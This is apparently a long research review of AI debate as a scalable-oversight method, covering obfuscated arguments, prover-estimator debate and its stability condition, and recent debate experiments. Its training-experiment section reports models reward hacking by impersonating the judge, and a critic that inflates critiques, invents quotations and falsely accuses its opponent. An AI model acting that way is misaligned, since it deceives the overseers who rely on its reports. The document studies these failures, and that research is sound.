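Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed doubly-efficient debate for debaters with limited computing power. An honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and the judge needs far less. The problem must come with a T-step procedure for settling it, and any step may ask for a human judgement. In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out all T steps, including her predictions of what people would say. Bob names a step he considers wrong, and the judge checks it by asking a person at most one question.

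Obfuscation fails here because Bob can carry out the same procedure and compare his results with Alice's. If she has made a false statement, he finds it in about the time the procedure takes, even if she has unlimited computing power.

The main theorems cover several versions. In the table, S is the amount of memory the procedure uses and l is the length of a question to a person. The table leaves out constant factors.

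| What the judge has to decide | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result of a T-step procedure | T log T | S log T | constant |
| The same, if debaters can question separate copies of each other | T log T | l log T | constant |
| The same with separate copies, if people's answers vary | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |
| Whether a solution Alice proposes passes a T-step check | T | l log T | constant |
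| The same, if people's answers vary | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

The last two rows don't count the work of finding the solution. "Constant" means the number of human answers doesn't grow with T, so a longer argument takes no more human time to judge.

When people's answers vary, K again bounds how far small errors in Alice's stated probabilities can shift the result. The guarantee is also weaker, because the judge accepts a true claim at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 40% of the time. A developer would therefore have to repeat the debate and take the majority verdict.

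The limit on K rules out much of what Alice would like to argue. Suppose her conclusion holds only if people accept all 1,000 steps. If the chance of acceptance falls from 100% to 99.9% at every step, the chance that people accept all of them falls from 100% to 37%. A change of 0.001 in each probability changes the result by 0.63, so K must be more than 600. The protocol saves human effort only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T, and the square root of 1,000 is about 32.

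The constant factors matter too, because a number of human answers that doesn't grow can still be too large to collect. With K equal to 1, the protocol as Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote it has the judge collect about 20 million human answers to the disputed question. A tighter analysis would presumably need far fewer.

### Arguments too long to write

Doubly-efficient debate removes the need for unlimited computing power, but somebody has to write out the whole argument in steps that people could check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a key requirement and limitation. Barnes and Christiano had already found a similar limit, concluding that if honest debaters can only run for polynomial time, one can essentially only trust answers in the class MA. These are answers with a proof of polynomial length that a judge who may toss coins can check in polynomial time. MA is probably much smaller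 than PSPACE, the class in Theorem 1.

There may be no argument short enough for a person to check, even though human judgement and an AI system's reasoning are both computations. On a widely held view, any realistic computer can imitate any other with only a polynomial slowdown, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that even this slowdown can be too large to be practical. If the number of steps is squared, for example, a million steps for an AI system become a trillion for a person. An AI system may also have learned a quick rule of thumb from its training data, and justifying that rule to a person could take about as many steps as there are items in the data.

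The debaters could try to avoid this by writing a short argument in steps that only AI systems can judge, then expanding just the step that Bob disputes. If each of 1,000 steps expands into 1,000 smaller ones, Alice writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. But Bob has to pick the false step before Alice expands it, and if neither debater can judge these steps, the argument is obfuscated again.

The post suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can judge such claims. In the factoring example, he multiplies two large primes, so he knows the factors of the product. He then asks a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate whether a particular interval contains one of them. If the copy confidently gives a wrong answer, Alice's other claims about intervals deserve little trust.

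For this to work, Bob must invent questions whose answers he knows and which Alice can't distinguish from the real ones. The post describes a cryptographic puzzle for which it is hard to produce even one question together with its answer. A commenter also objected that the copy could say "I don't know". According to the reply, Bob would then need evidence that the two questions are equally hard, and nobody on the team knew how to formalise this. In a debate about probes, Bob could write a technical case with a deliberate mistake and see whether a copy of Alice finds it. He would still have to show that his mistake is about as hard to spot as the one in her forecast.

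### Does the claim about probes have such an argument?

Some claims about probes clearly have a written argument that people could check. A review of published experiments could list every study and give reasons for including or excluding each one, as in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' caffeine example. Even if the review ran to thousands of pages, a person would only need to judge the step that Bob disputes.

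The deadline version is much less promising. Barnes and Christiano believe that experts can justifiably be 90% confident in a claim far more often than they can, in reasonable time, write an argument that would make a layperson equally confident. A researcher who has watched many detection methods fail may well be right that probes will fail too. To write out the full argument, the researcher would have to describe those methods and justify each comparison to someone without the same experience. Nobody has shown that such an argument would ever reach steps that a layperson can check. The adversary version also lacks much of the evidence that the argument would need.

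The theorems also don't guarantee that an honest Alice will win if she correctly predicts that probes will pass but can't write out a checkable case. Debate would then favour conclusions whose supporting arguments are easy to write out, which may not be the ones the best-informed researchers believe.

### Running Bob yourself

If Alice has to write out the whole argument anyway, the judge may not need a second AI system, as Barnes and Christiano pointed out in 2020. A developer with enough computing power to check every step could have both debaters write out their full arguments, then have an AI model trained to imitate a human check them for flaws.

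In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (October 2026), Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız proved that an AI system cannot, in general, prove a claim about confidential data, such as medical records, without revealing the data. To extend the proof to debate, they showed how to remove the second debater. If the honest opponent's strategy is efficient, the judge can run it and use it to question the remaining debater, Alice.

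Both guarantees carry over. The honest strategy, whoever runs it, defeats any Alice who defends a false claim. An honest Alice with a true claim wins against every opponent, including one who uses this strategy. In this sense, a debate with an efficient honest opponent collapses to an argument by a single AI system. The result covers only debates in which an honest Bob needs at most polynomial time, so it doesn't apply to the unlimited debaters of Theorem 1.

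The judge now has to do all of Bob's work as well. In a debate about a procedure with a million steps that each need a human judgement, Bob would predict all million answers, and the judge would ask a person about one. A judge who runs Bob's strategy may need all million answers, and getting them from a predictive model means trusting that model. For efficient debates, then, a second debater can greatly reduce the work of verification but doesn't extend what a patient judge could verify.

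This saving can be worth a lot. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI system drafting a long contract, in which one misplaced comma may cost millions. If a contract has 10,000 clauses and one of them is harmful, a lawyer who reads 100 at random will miss it 99% of the time. A second AI system can read every clause and point to the bad one, and the lawyer can then quickly confirm the problem.

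The judge gets this benefit only if Bob looks for the flaw and reports it. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate assumes two equally able AI systems, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, add that this amounts to having a powerful AI system on the judge's side, although oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any AI system is trustworthy. A defender of debate can reply that Bob needn't be honest by nature, because training rewards him for exposing Alice's errors. This reply is reasonable for contracts but weaker for obfuscated arguments, where Bob can't expose the error and so never earns the reward.

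One AI system can be enough if the argument is robust, meaning its conclusion would hold even if a small fraction of the human answers were wrong. A false conclusion then requires many false answers, so the judge can find one by checking a random sample. Guan and colleagues also let the judge return the AI system to an earlier saved state and question it again, so that it can't adjust its answers to fit earlier questions. They tested this on computations that used an image classifier's answers in place of human ones. The largest would have needed about 67 million answers, but across all sizes the judge typically checked only about 76.

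Chiesa and colleagues propose another method that uses a single AI system. A trusted party signs every human answer, and the AI system then proves its claim from the signed record. The conclusion doesn't need to be robust. However, a person still has to give every answer that the full procedure calls for, so this method doesn't save the human time that debate was supposed to save.

A single false step can overturn Alice's 1,000-step case for probes. Spot checks would probably miss that step, and in an obfuscated argument Bob can't find it either. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) offers a protocol that mitigates the problem if Alice's argument meets a stability condition.

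## Do arguments about research agendas meet the stability condition of prover-estimator debate?

In prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues call Alice the prover and Bob the estimator. Bob only has to say how likely each of Alice's subclaims is to be true, and no longer has to find the false step. Alice then has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong, which she can't do if she has built an argument whose flaw she can't locate either.

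### The protocol, step by step

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward in proportion to the probability he gives her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, then splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob states probabilities for the subclaims, and a rule accepted in advance turns them into a probability for the claim. If this differs from his earlier figure in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
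4. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for it.
5. After d splits, a person judges the one statement that remains. Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's last probability is from that answer, and in which direction.

The game between Alice and Bob is zero-sum. The stakes grow by a constant factor each round, so the last round counts most. It is also the only round that uses human judgement; the earlier rounds just compare Bob's probabilities with one another.

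Suppose Bob gives a claim a 40% chance. Alice says this is too low and splits the claim into four premises that must all hold. If Bob gives each premise a 95% chance and treats them as independent, the claim's probability comes to 81%, and Alice gains from the 41-point gap. Bob can close the gap by lowering the premises' probabilities. But if the premises are true, those probabilities are also too low, and Alice can pick one of the premises for the next round.

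Alice no longer gains from an obfuscated argument. Suppose she again writes "no factor" next to each of ten intervals, and neither debater knows which one contains a factor. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks an interval at random and says his figure is too low, nine times in ten she is right and gains on a gap of 10 points, but one time in ten she is wrong and loses on a gap of 90, so on average she gains nothing. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares this to reviewing a program written as one giant function, where a reviewer can be fairly sure that there are bugs without knowing where they are.

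### What Theorem 6.1 guarantees

The main theorem concerns Alice's total payoff V and uses two conditions on her argument, stability and provability. The argument is stable with parameter ρ if small errors in the subclaims' probabilities shift the conclusion by at most ρ times the size of those errors. It is provable if the AI playing Alice can correctly answer every subclaim that might come up.

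- **Completeness.** Suppose each condition holds on all but a fraction γ of questions. Then Alice has an honest strategy that, on all but 2γ of questions, gives her an expected payoff E[V] ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1), however much computing power Bob has.
- **Soundness.** For every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who holds her average payoff over all questions to E[V] ≤ P(Alice answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η. A smaller η requires a larger Bob.

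Soundness requires neither stability nor provability, so a dishonest Alice can't gain on average from an unstable argument or from subclaims that nobody can answer. But an honest Alice with a true claim may not gain from such an argument either.

The soundness proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it doesn't give developers a way to find him. The proof constructs Bob by repeatedly correcting his probabilities wherever Alice could distinguish them from the truth. Each correction uses the true answers, which would take exponential computing power to obtain. The construction also starts from a fixed strategy for Alice, so the result describes a game in which Alice commits first and Bob responds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend training Bob for several steps after each change to Alice.

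The debaters must also know roughly the same things. In the comments on the 2025 post, Irving explained that if Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may steer the argument in ways that Bob can't defend against. A developer can largely meet this condition by using two copies of the same model.

### The correction of July 2026

The original theorem, published in June 2025, was wrong because it misdefined stability. The definition limited Bob's error on each subclaim separately for every possible set of answers to the earlier subclaims. This effectively assumed that his errors were almost independent, although the protocol lets him say that many subclaims are likely to be false together.

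For example, take nine studies that all support a claim, where the claim counts as true if most of them do. If Bob can be off by at most 10 percentage points on each study, whatever the others show, then the probability he gives the claim is off by less than a tenth of a point, because five independent errors are very unlikely. But he could say there is an 18% chance that five of the nine studies, chosen at random, are wrong together. That would put him off by 18 points on the claim while he is still off by only 10 on each study.

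The corrected definition limits only Bob's overall probability for each subclaim and allows any correlation between subclaims. If each of these probabilities is within ε of the truth, the resulting probability for the claim must be within ρε of the truth. The original version required ρ to be below 1, so errors had to shrink from the subclaims to the claim. Beth Barnes pointed out in the comments on the 2025 post that this ruled out any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. The corrected theorem allows errors to grow, but Alice's guaranteed payoff shrinks as a result. It was originally about 1/n for a question of n bits and is now 1/ρ^(d+1), which is tiny for an argument that is sensitive to small errors in its subclaims.

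### Calculating ρ for a majority and a conjunction

Suppose 200 out of 300 studies support a claim, and the claim counts as true if more than half do. At least 50 of the 200 would have to be wrong for the claim to be false. If Bob wants to lower the claim's probability by 40 points, he can say there is a 40% chance that 50 of the 200, chosen at random, are wrong. Each study then has a 40% × 50/200 = 10% chance of being wrong. He is off by 40 points on the claim and 10 points on each supporting study, so ρ is 4. He can't make ρ any higher, because the claim fails only when at least 50 of those 200 studies are wrong.

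Suppose the claim needs q premises, and all of them are true. Bob says there is a 40% chance that exactly one premise, chosen at random, is false, and a 60% chance that none is. The chance that any particular premise is false is then 40%/q, so his error on the claim is q times his error on each premise. The factor can't be larger than q, because the chance that at least one premise is false never exceeds the sum of their separate chances. A conjunction of q true premises therefore has ρ = q. With ten premises, Bob can give a true claim a probability of zero while giving every premise a 90% chance.

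The gap narrows with each further split. The table shows how far off Bob must be, in percentage points, if he gives a true claim a probability of zero and keeps his probabilities consistent.

| Statement | Majority, ρ = 4 | Ten premises, ρ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The original claim | 100 | 100 |
| A subclaim after one split | 25 | 10 |
| After two splits | 6.25 | 1 |
| After three splits, when a person judges it | 1.6 | 0.1 |

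Raising the stakes by a factor of ρ each round compensates for the shrinking gap, so Alice still comes out ahead. But on a scale where the last round is worth 1, an honest Alice is guaranteed only 1/4⁴ = 1/256 with ρ = 4 and 1/10⁴ = 1/10,000 with ρ = 10. By the soundness bound, an Alice who answers 10% of questions wrongly can earn close to 90% of that amount, so to reward accuracy, training would have to detect a difference in average payoff of about 1/2,560 with ρ = 4 and 1/100,000 with ρ = 10.

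The size of ρ also determines how much work the protocol saves. Three levels of splitting into 300 subclaims each produce 27 million possible leaf statements, but for a two-thirds majority the difficulty grows with 4³, or 64. With three levels of splitting into ten necessary premises each, the difficulty grows with 10³, or 1,000, which is also the number of leaf statements, so the protocol does no better than a random search.

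### What shape does the case for an agenda have?

A researcher could present the evidence for probes in several ways. The same calculation gives ρ for each, assuming Alice's premises are true. The last column gives the payoff she can count on after three splits of the same shape.

| Shape of the argument | ρ | Guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One decisive premise | 1 | 1 |
| Ten premises, of which any eight are enough | 3.3 | 1/123 |
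| 200 of 300 studies in favour | 4 | 1/256 |
| The same studies, plus one assumption that must also hold | 5 | 1/625 |
| Ten premises, all necessary | 10 | 1/10,000 |
| 50 of 99 studies in favour | 50 | 1/6,250,000 |

The deadline version of the claim about probes starts as a conjunction of four necessary premises: the probe has to catch enough side-task steps, raise few false alarms, use a cut-off that carries over from separate data, and use little compute. This gives ρ = 4, which is no worse than for a two-thirds majority. The difficulty comes at lower levels, if each premise needs a long technical argument. Alice can keep ρ small by repeatedly dividing such an argument in half, but this adds splits. For 1,000 necessary steps, she needs ten halvings with ρ = 2, and her guaranteed payoff is 1/2¹¹, or 1/2,048.

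Excluding highly sensitive arguments is reasonable when they depend on fallible human judgements. Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction, and Chen and colleagues argue that a result isn't very meaningful if changing a few human answers would alter it. Researchers who combine studies statistically already run a similar check, leaving out each study in turn to see whether the conclusion changes. This check is weaker than stability, which also allows for many studies being wrong together.

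Still, a true claim may have only unstable arguments. Barnes praised the technical work in the 2025 paper but thought it should not change people's views much on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In the physics debates, honest arguments were also long and depended on every step, so a protocol that does not cover such arguments doesn't solve the original examples. Barnes acknowledged that the honest debaters might have used the wrong tactics and could have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence.

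Brown-Cohen and Irving proposed a general way of doing this in 2025. Alice backs each statement with several independent pieces of evidence and takes a majority vote, a method John von Neumann used to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. But under the corrected definition, this alone doesn't reduce ρ, because Bob can still say that the pieces of evidence fail together. If nine unanimous studies support each of ten necessary premises, ρ is 18, compared with 10 for the bare premises. Three separate arguments, each with ten necessary premises, have a combined ρ of 10, the same as one of them alone. To benefit from independence, Alice would have to convince the judge that the evidence is independent, and the protocol has no step for checking this. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a person given three pieces of evidence could tell if they were independent.

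For some research questions, it isn't even clear what would count as independent evidence. Jacob Pfau suggested testing debate on questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, when only the debaters can see the proof. The debaters would have to argue from research taste, for instance about which proof is more natural. Pfau meant this as a stand-in for research advice, such as which experiment to run next.

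### One decisive assumption

The case for an agenda may depend on a single assumption, such as the ten papers' shared assumption that instructed and spontaneous lies look alike inside a model. This dependence adds little instability. A premise that decides the conclusion by itself has ρ = 1, because an error of 10 points in the premise shifts the conclusion by 10 points. Adding the assumption to the two-thirds majority raises ρ only from 4 to 5.

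The argument fails the provability condition. Suppose the assumption is true, but neither debater knows this. Bob gives it a 50% chance, which is too low, but Alice has no grounds for saying so. If the debate ends on that statement, the judge can't tell either. The completeness guarantee then no longer applies to Alice, and Bob can keep her payoff as low as if she were guessing. The protocol can therefore reject a true and stable argument.

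This is often the right outcome, since nobody in the debate knew that the agenda would scale. But it means the protocol can't reward a correct forecast that rests on an assumption the debaters can't settle.

Irving stressed in the comments that provability can't be dropped. Mathematical techniques can rewrite a problem so that every answer is reflected in an enormous number of other values. This produces plenty of evidence, and therefore stability in theory, but no realistic debater could work out those values. An argument about an agenda could have a similar fault if Alice made it more stable by adding premises she couldn't assess.

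### Correlated evidence

Prover-estimator debate partly answers the objection by Bowkis and colleagues about correlated evidence, because Bob can make his probability for each subclaim depend on the answers to the others. For ten papers that share a framework, he can assign an 80% chance that all ten support the claim and a 20% chance that none does. The probability that a majority supports the claim is then 80%. It would be 97% if he gave each paper an 80% chance and treated them as independent.

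The correlation is lost once Alice picks a paper, because only Bob's overall probability for that paper passes to the next round. That probability is 80% whether or not he links the papers, so nothing in the rest of the debate reveals whether he was right to link them. He also can't link subclaims in different parts of the argument. The same doubtful assumption might affect both the probe's accuracy and its cut-off, but after the first split the debate follows only one of these.

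Allowing for correlation also takes a lot of computation. Bob has to assign probabilities to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations to describe every possible correlation among ten yes-or-no subclaims. In the soundness proof, his size grows in proportion to q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims, and to 1/η². The exponential part is 64 for two subclaims, about 33,000 for five and about a billion for ten. For the 300 studies it is 2⁹⁰⁰, which no computer could handle. Even for a small majority, such as six of nine studies in favour, where ρ is only 3, the exponential part is about 134 million.

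These figures describe one way of constructing Bob. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have not shown that every suitable Bob must be so large. A trained model might estimate correlations well without listing every combination, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

### An average over many questions

The soundness guarantee holds on average over a distribution of questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use it to show that if neither debater can gain much by changing strategy, Alice answers less than a fraction 5ε of the questions wrongly, where ε is a tolerance the developer chooses. A smaller ε requires a larger Bob and a smaller share of questions that lack a stable, provable argument.

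With a tolerance of 1% and 10,000 research questions, Alice could be wrong on almost 500. This may be acceptable in training, where the aim is to reward accuracy across many questions. But a developer may decide only once whether to rely on probes for a powerful model, and that question could easily be one of the 500. The errors could also be concentrated in questions about future models, which may be much harder than the others. If the distribution contained nothing like the agenda question, the average provides no guarantee for it.

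Developers can monitor training by tracking Alice's average payoff. If it stays below the level implied by completeness, either training hasn't worked or too many questions lack suitable arguments. But the average can't show whether a particular answer is right, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that even the payoff on a single question is only imperfectly correlated with correctness.

Li and colleagues removed this limitation in October 2026 with a protocol that works on each question separately. After Alice splits the claim into subclaims and answers them, Bob calculates whether the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in her answers. If it is, she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from his calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

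Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers support her claim when in fact no majority does. She must have wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers in her favour. Bob doesn't need to know which ones. If he picks at random from the papers she counted in favour, he has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of picking a misdescribed one. If Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single error could reverse the verdict, so Bob can reject her argument as too sensitive.

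One run of this protocol with d splits has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of catching a false claim. With three splits and ρ = 4, that is 1 in 64, so the developer needs up to 191 runs to catch a false claim with 95% probability, or up to 2,995 if ρ = 10. An honest Alice with a true claim wins every run if she can answer every subclaim and her argument isn't too sensitive. Each debater also does best by following the honest strategy whatever the other does, which should make training easier than in a game where Bob has to respond to a particular Alice.

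Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions. To be right 95% of the time about an argument with three splits, a protocol needs at least 58 human answers if ρ is 4 at every split and 900 if ρ is 10. The lower bound assumes that every leaf statement is a separate question.

### When the judge is wrong

Both protocols still treat the human answer in the last round as correct. In Li and colleagues' protocol, if people randomly misjudge even 1% of leaf statements, an honest Alice has only about a 15% chance of winning all 191 runs. The developer could tolerate some losses, but with ρ = 10 a false claim may be caught in only 0.1% of runs, while human error alone makes a true claim lose 1% of them. The error rate would presumably be far higher than 1% for the disputed research judgements that safety researchers agree on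 only about half the time.

Systematic errors are worse because more runs don't average them out. In the comments on the 2025 post, Charlie Steiner asked what happens if people rate claims as more probable when they sound positive. Alice could exploit this because she writes the subclaims and chooses which one to pursue. Bob could try to predict the biased human answers, but those may contradict one another, and Alice gains whenever his estimates are inconsistent. Irving agreed that this is a big issue, noting that many organisations plan to use methods like debate for automated safety research and that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes. If judges share this optimism about probes, a debate about probes will reflect it.

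Formal proof could reduce reliance on people. A proof checker such as Lean would verify the claims that researchers can state and prove formally, and debate would handle only the fuzzier ones. This could help long arguments a lot. If Lean checks 990 of 1,000 necessary steps, only ten are left for debate, and ρ for a single split falls from 1,000 to 10.

A formal proof could show that a probe's cut-off, chosen on one sample, will produce few false alarms on new data from the same source. Whether a 2028 model's activations count as the same source would still be a matter for debate. Much of an agenda may be formal, but the decisive assumption is usually one that Lean can't check. The error in the 2025 theorem is a related warning, because a proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from a definition but not that the definition is the right one.

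### Training models on the protocol

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, as prover and estimator. They used QuALITY, a test with multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words. A typical debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge, with a majority vote over repeated checks.

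Training ran for up to 100 rounds, with three debates per claim. After every round, Guan and Hou adjusted the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's answers. They updated the prover by reinforcement learning only every fifth round, so that the estimator had time to respond to each new prover.

Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and its probabilities did not steadily improve. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did little better. The largest needed four days and 200 gigabytes of graphics memory for 120 rounds.

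A sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version suggests why. The prover's subclaims drifted from the claim they were supposed to support, and the final statement wasn't directly related to the one before it. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level even though it was given the passage. Stability has no clear meaning without a proper decomposition, so the conditions of the theorem did not hold.

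Guan and Hou report that the agents settled into degenerate strategies, which exploited weaknesses in the estimator or made the debate uninformative. They attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training can learn, and argue that the models' small size doesn't fully explain it. Their measurements support a narrower conclusion. The prover hardly changed, so it didn't clearly learn to exploit anything, and results from three small models can't show what a much more capable one would do. The experiment also departed from the protocol by training the estimator directly on the judge's answers to subclaims instead of on the zero-sum payoff.

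Guan and Hou say their results don't refute the framework. They kept the debates shallow and included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so they never tested resistance to obfuscation. As next steps, they propose making the judge's answers reliable, checking that subclaims bear on their parent claims, and training the estimator on its own until its probabilities are accurate. Only then would they train both models together and test them on deep arguments with hidden flaws.

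## What have debate experiments shown, and on what kinds of question?

Guan and Hou's models never learned to play prover-estimator debate. Most other experiments use much simpler games, in which two debaters argue for opposing answers over a few turns, or one proposes an answer and the other criticises it. These games have so few turns, and don't split claims into subclaims, that they correspond at best to the lowest levels of the hierarchy behind Theorem 1.

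Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. In many studies, the experimenter assigns that answer at random, so the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. A stricter test compares debate with the judge's unaided answers.

### Stories the judge hasn't read

The early experiments mostly used QuALITY, the reading test that Guan and Hou also used. The debaters could read the whole story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted. Software could verify the quotes. The dataset included the correct answers.

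In two 2022 experiments with human debaters, debate didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues (2023) then hired competitive debaters and found that judges were clearly more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) got a similar result with AI debaters, and their judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found the same link between persuasiveness and accuracy when models learned to debate by playing against themselves.

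Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), tested how much of this success depended on the hidden text. Debate beat consultancy on all nine of their tasks, which used AI judges. When the text was hidden from the judge, debate also beat the judge answering alone, but not a judge who could read the text. On mathematics, science and logic questions, where everyone had the same information, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone. Much of the earlier gain therefore probably came from debaters showing the judge evidence it lacked.

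### Training on competition mathematics

The 2018 paper proposed debate as a training method, but most of these experiments only had existing models debate. In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate as training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in a well-known American mathematics contest. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems itself and was not trained during the experiment.

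In the baseline, Alice wrote a solution, the judge voted on it eight times, and her reward was the share of votes in her favour. In the debate version, Bob wrote a critique before the judge voted, and his reward was the share of votes against her. The same model played both Alice and Bob. The researchers had a reference answer to every problem but used it only to measure accuracy. In a third version, they rewarded Alice for matching the reference answer, to estimate how much she could learn from an error-free judge.

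Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% in the baseline, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the reference answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the reference answers, but the gain was only 2.1 percentage points.

After the peak, Alice learned in the baseline to insert comments impersonating the judge or Bob, and she did this in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, a pattern known as reward hacking. When Bob took part, the judge's verdicts remained about as reliable as before, and Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. A developer with reference answers could stop training the baseline at its peak. Nobody has such answers for research questions, so a method that stays near its peak would be worth far more than two points.

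However, Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs he wrote longer and longer critiques until he won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words. They think debate training will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players in some such way. But Bob may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error, as would often be the case in a technical argument about probes.

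The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. Bob then routinely invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply made the verdicts more reliable and brought her accuracy nearly to its level in debates with the normal judge.

In a post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say they mostly don't mind if Bob lies, because they keep only Alice's first answer once training is over, so Bob's job is to make her answers better. This is reasonable for training, but someone who holds a debate to decide whether one agenda will scale needs the judge to reach the correct verdict in that particular debate.

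Another of the team's experiments suggests that this is harder. They rewarded Bob for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, taken from the reference answers, whether or not it favoured Alice, and he improved only slowly. When they instead rewarded him for classifying solutions as correct or incorrect himself, he learned to do so accurately, so a debater may be able to recognise the truth but unable to convince a judge of it.

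### When a critic helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for conditions under which a critic improves a judge's verdicts. They did not train any models. One model proposed a solution, and a second copy of it could agree or disagree with the solution, so neither copy had to defend an answer it judged wrong. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, the proposer defended its own solution without a critic.

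The questions were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must infer the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Test cases determined whether a program was correct, and a hidden target grid determined whether a puzzle solution was. Elasky and colleagues measured the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

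| Task | Debater (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | 14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | 1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | 15.7 |

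The three large gains are statistically significant, though the first fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Elasky and colleagues found that two things mattered. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge had to check the critic's objections, not only summarise them. With only five pairs, they treat this as a well-supported hypothesis. The debater's advantage at solving problems doesn't explain the pattern, since the second pair had a wider gap than the first but gained nothing.

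They suggest testing for both conditions before relying on debate. This is easy for programming, because test cases show how often the critic and the judge are right. A developer working with forecasts about research agendas would need a large set of past forecasts with known outcomes to find out whether Bob is better than the judge. The judge would also need something to check. A critic of a program can name an input on which it fails, and a critic of a puzzle solution can point to a square that contradicts the examples. A critic who says that an experiment doesn't carry over to larger models gives the judge nothing comparable to check.

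It is less clear that the critic has to learn to win. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment generated 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. Instead of training models, it simulated optimisation by favouring the solutions and critiques that did best with the judge. The 28 main problems came from programming, ARC puzzles and formal proofs in Lean, where a program can check the answers. Choosing solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy on the programming problems, and adding a critique fixed this. But using the most effective critiques instead of ordinary ones made no measurable difference.

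Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary experiments that critics that didn't learn alongside Alice were no better than having no critic, and they consider joint training essential. The results may differ because Arcadia Alignment could only select from answers the model already gave, whereas training can produce new tricks, such as impersonating the judge. The disagreement matters for the theory because Theorem 1 assumes optimal play. If an ordinary critic does just as well, the experiments support the value of a second opinion more than the value of competition between Alice and Bob.

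### Disputed and unfamiliar facts

Publicly disputed claims are closer to research claims than programming problems are. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer bacterial and viral aerosols than surgical masks. Half the judges held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were sceptics. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judges could ask questions. The correct answers came from CheckCOVID, a dataset in which experts had checked each claim against journal articles.

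Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues to the judge. Most of debate's advantage came from judges with mainstream views. Among sceptics, debate's lead over consultancy was less than five points, which could easily be chance. In consultancy, judges who started with the right answer kept it only about half the time when the adviser argued against it.

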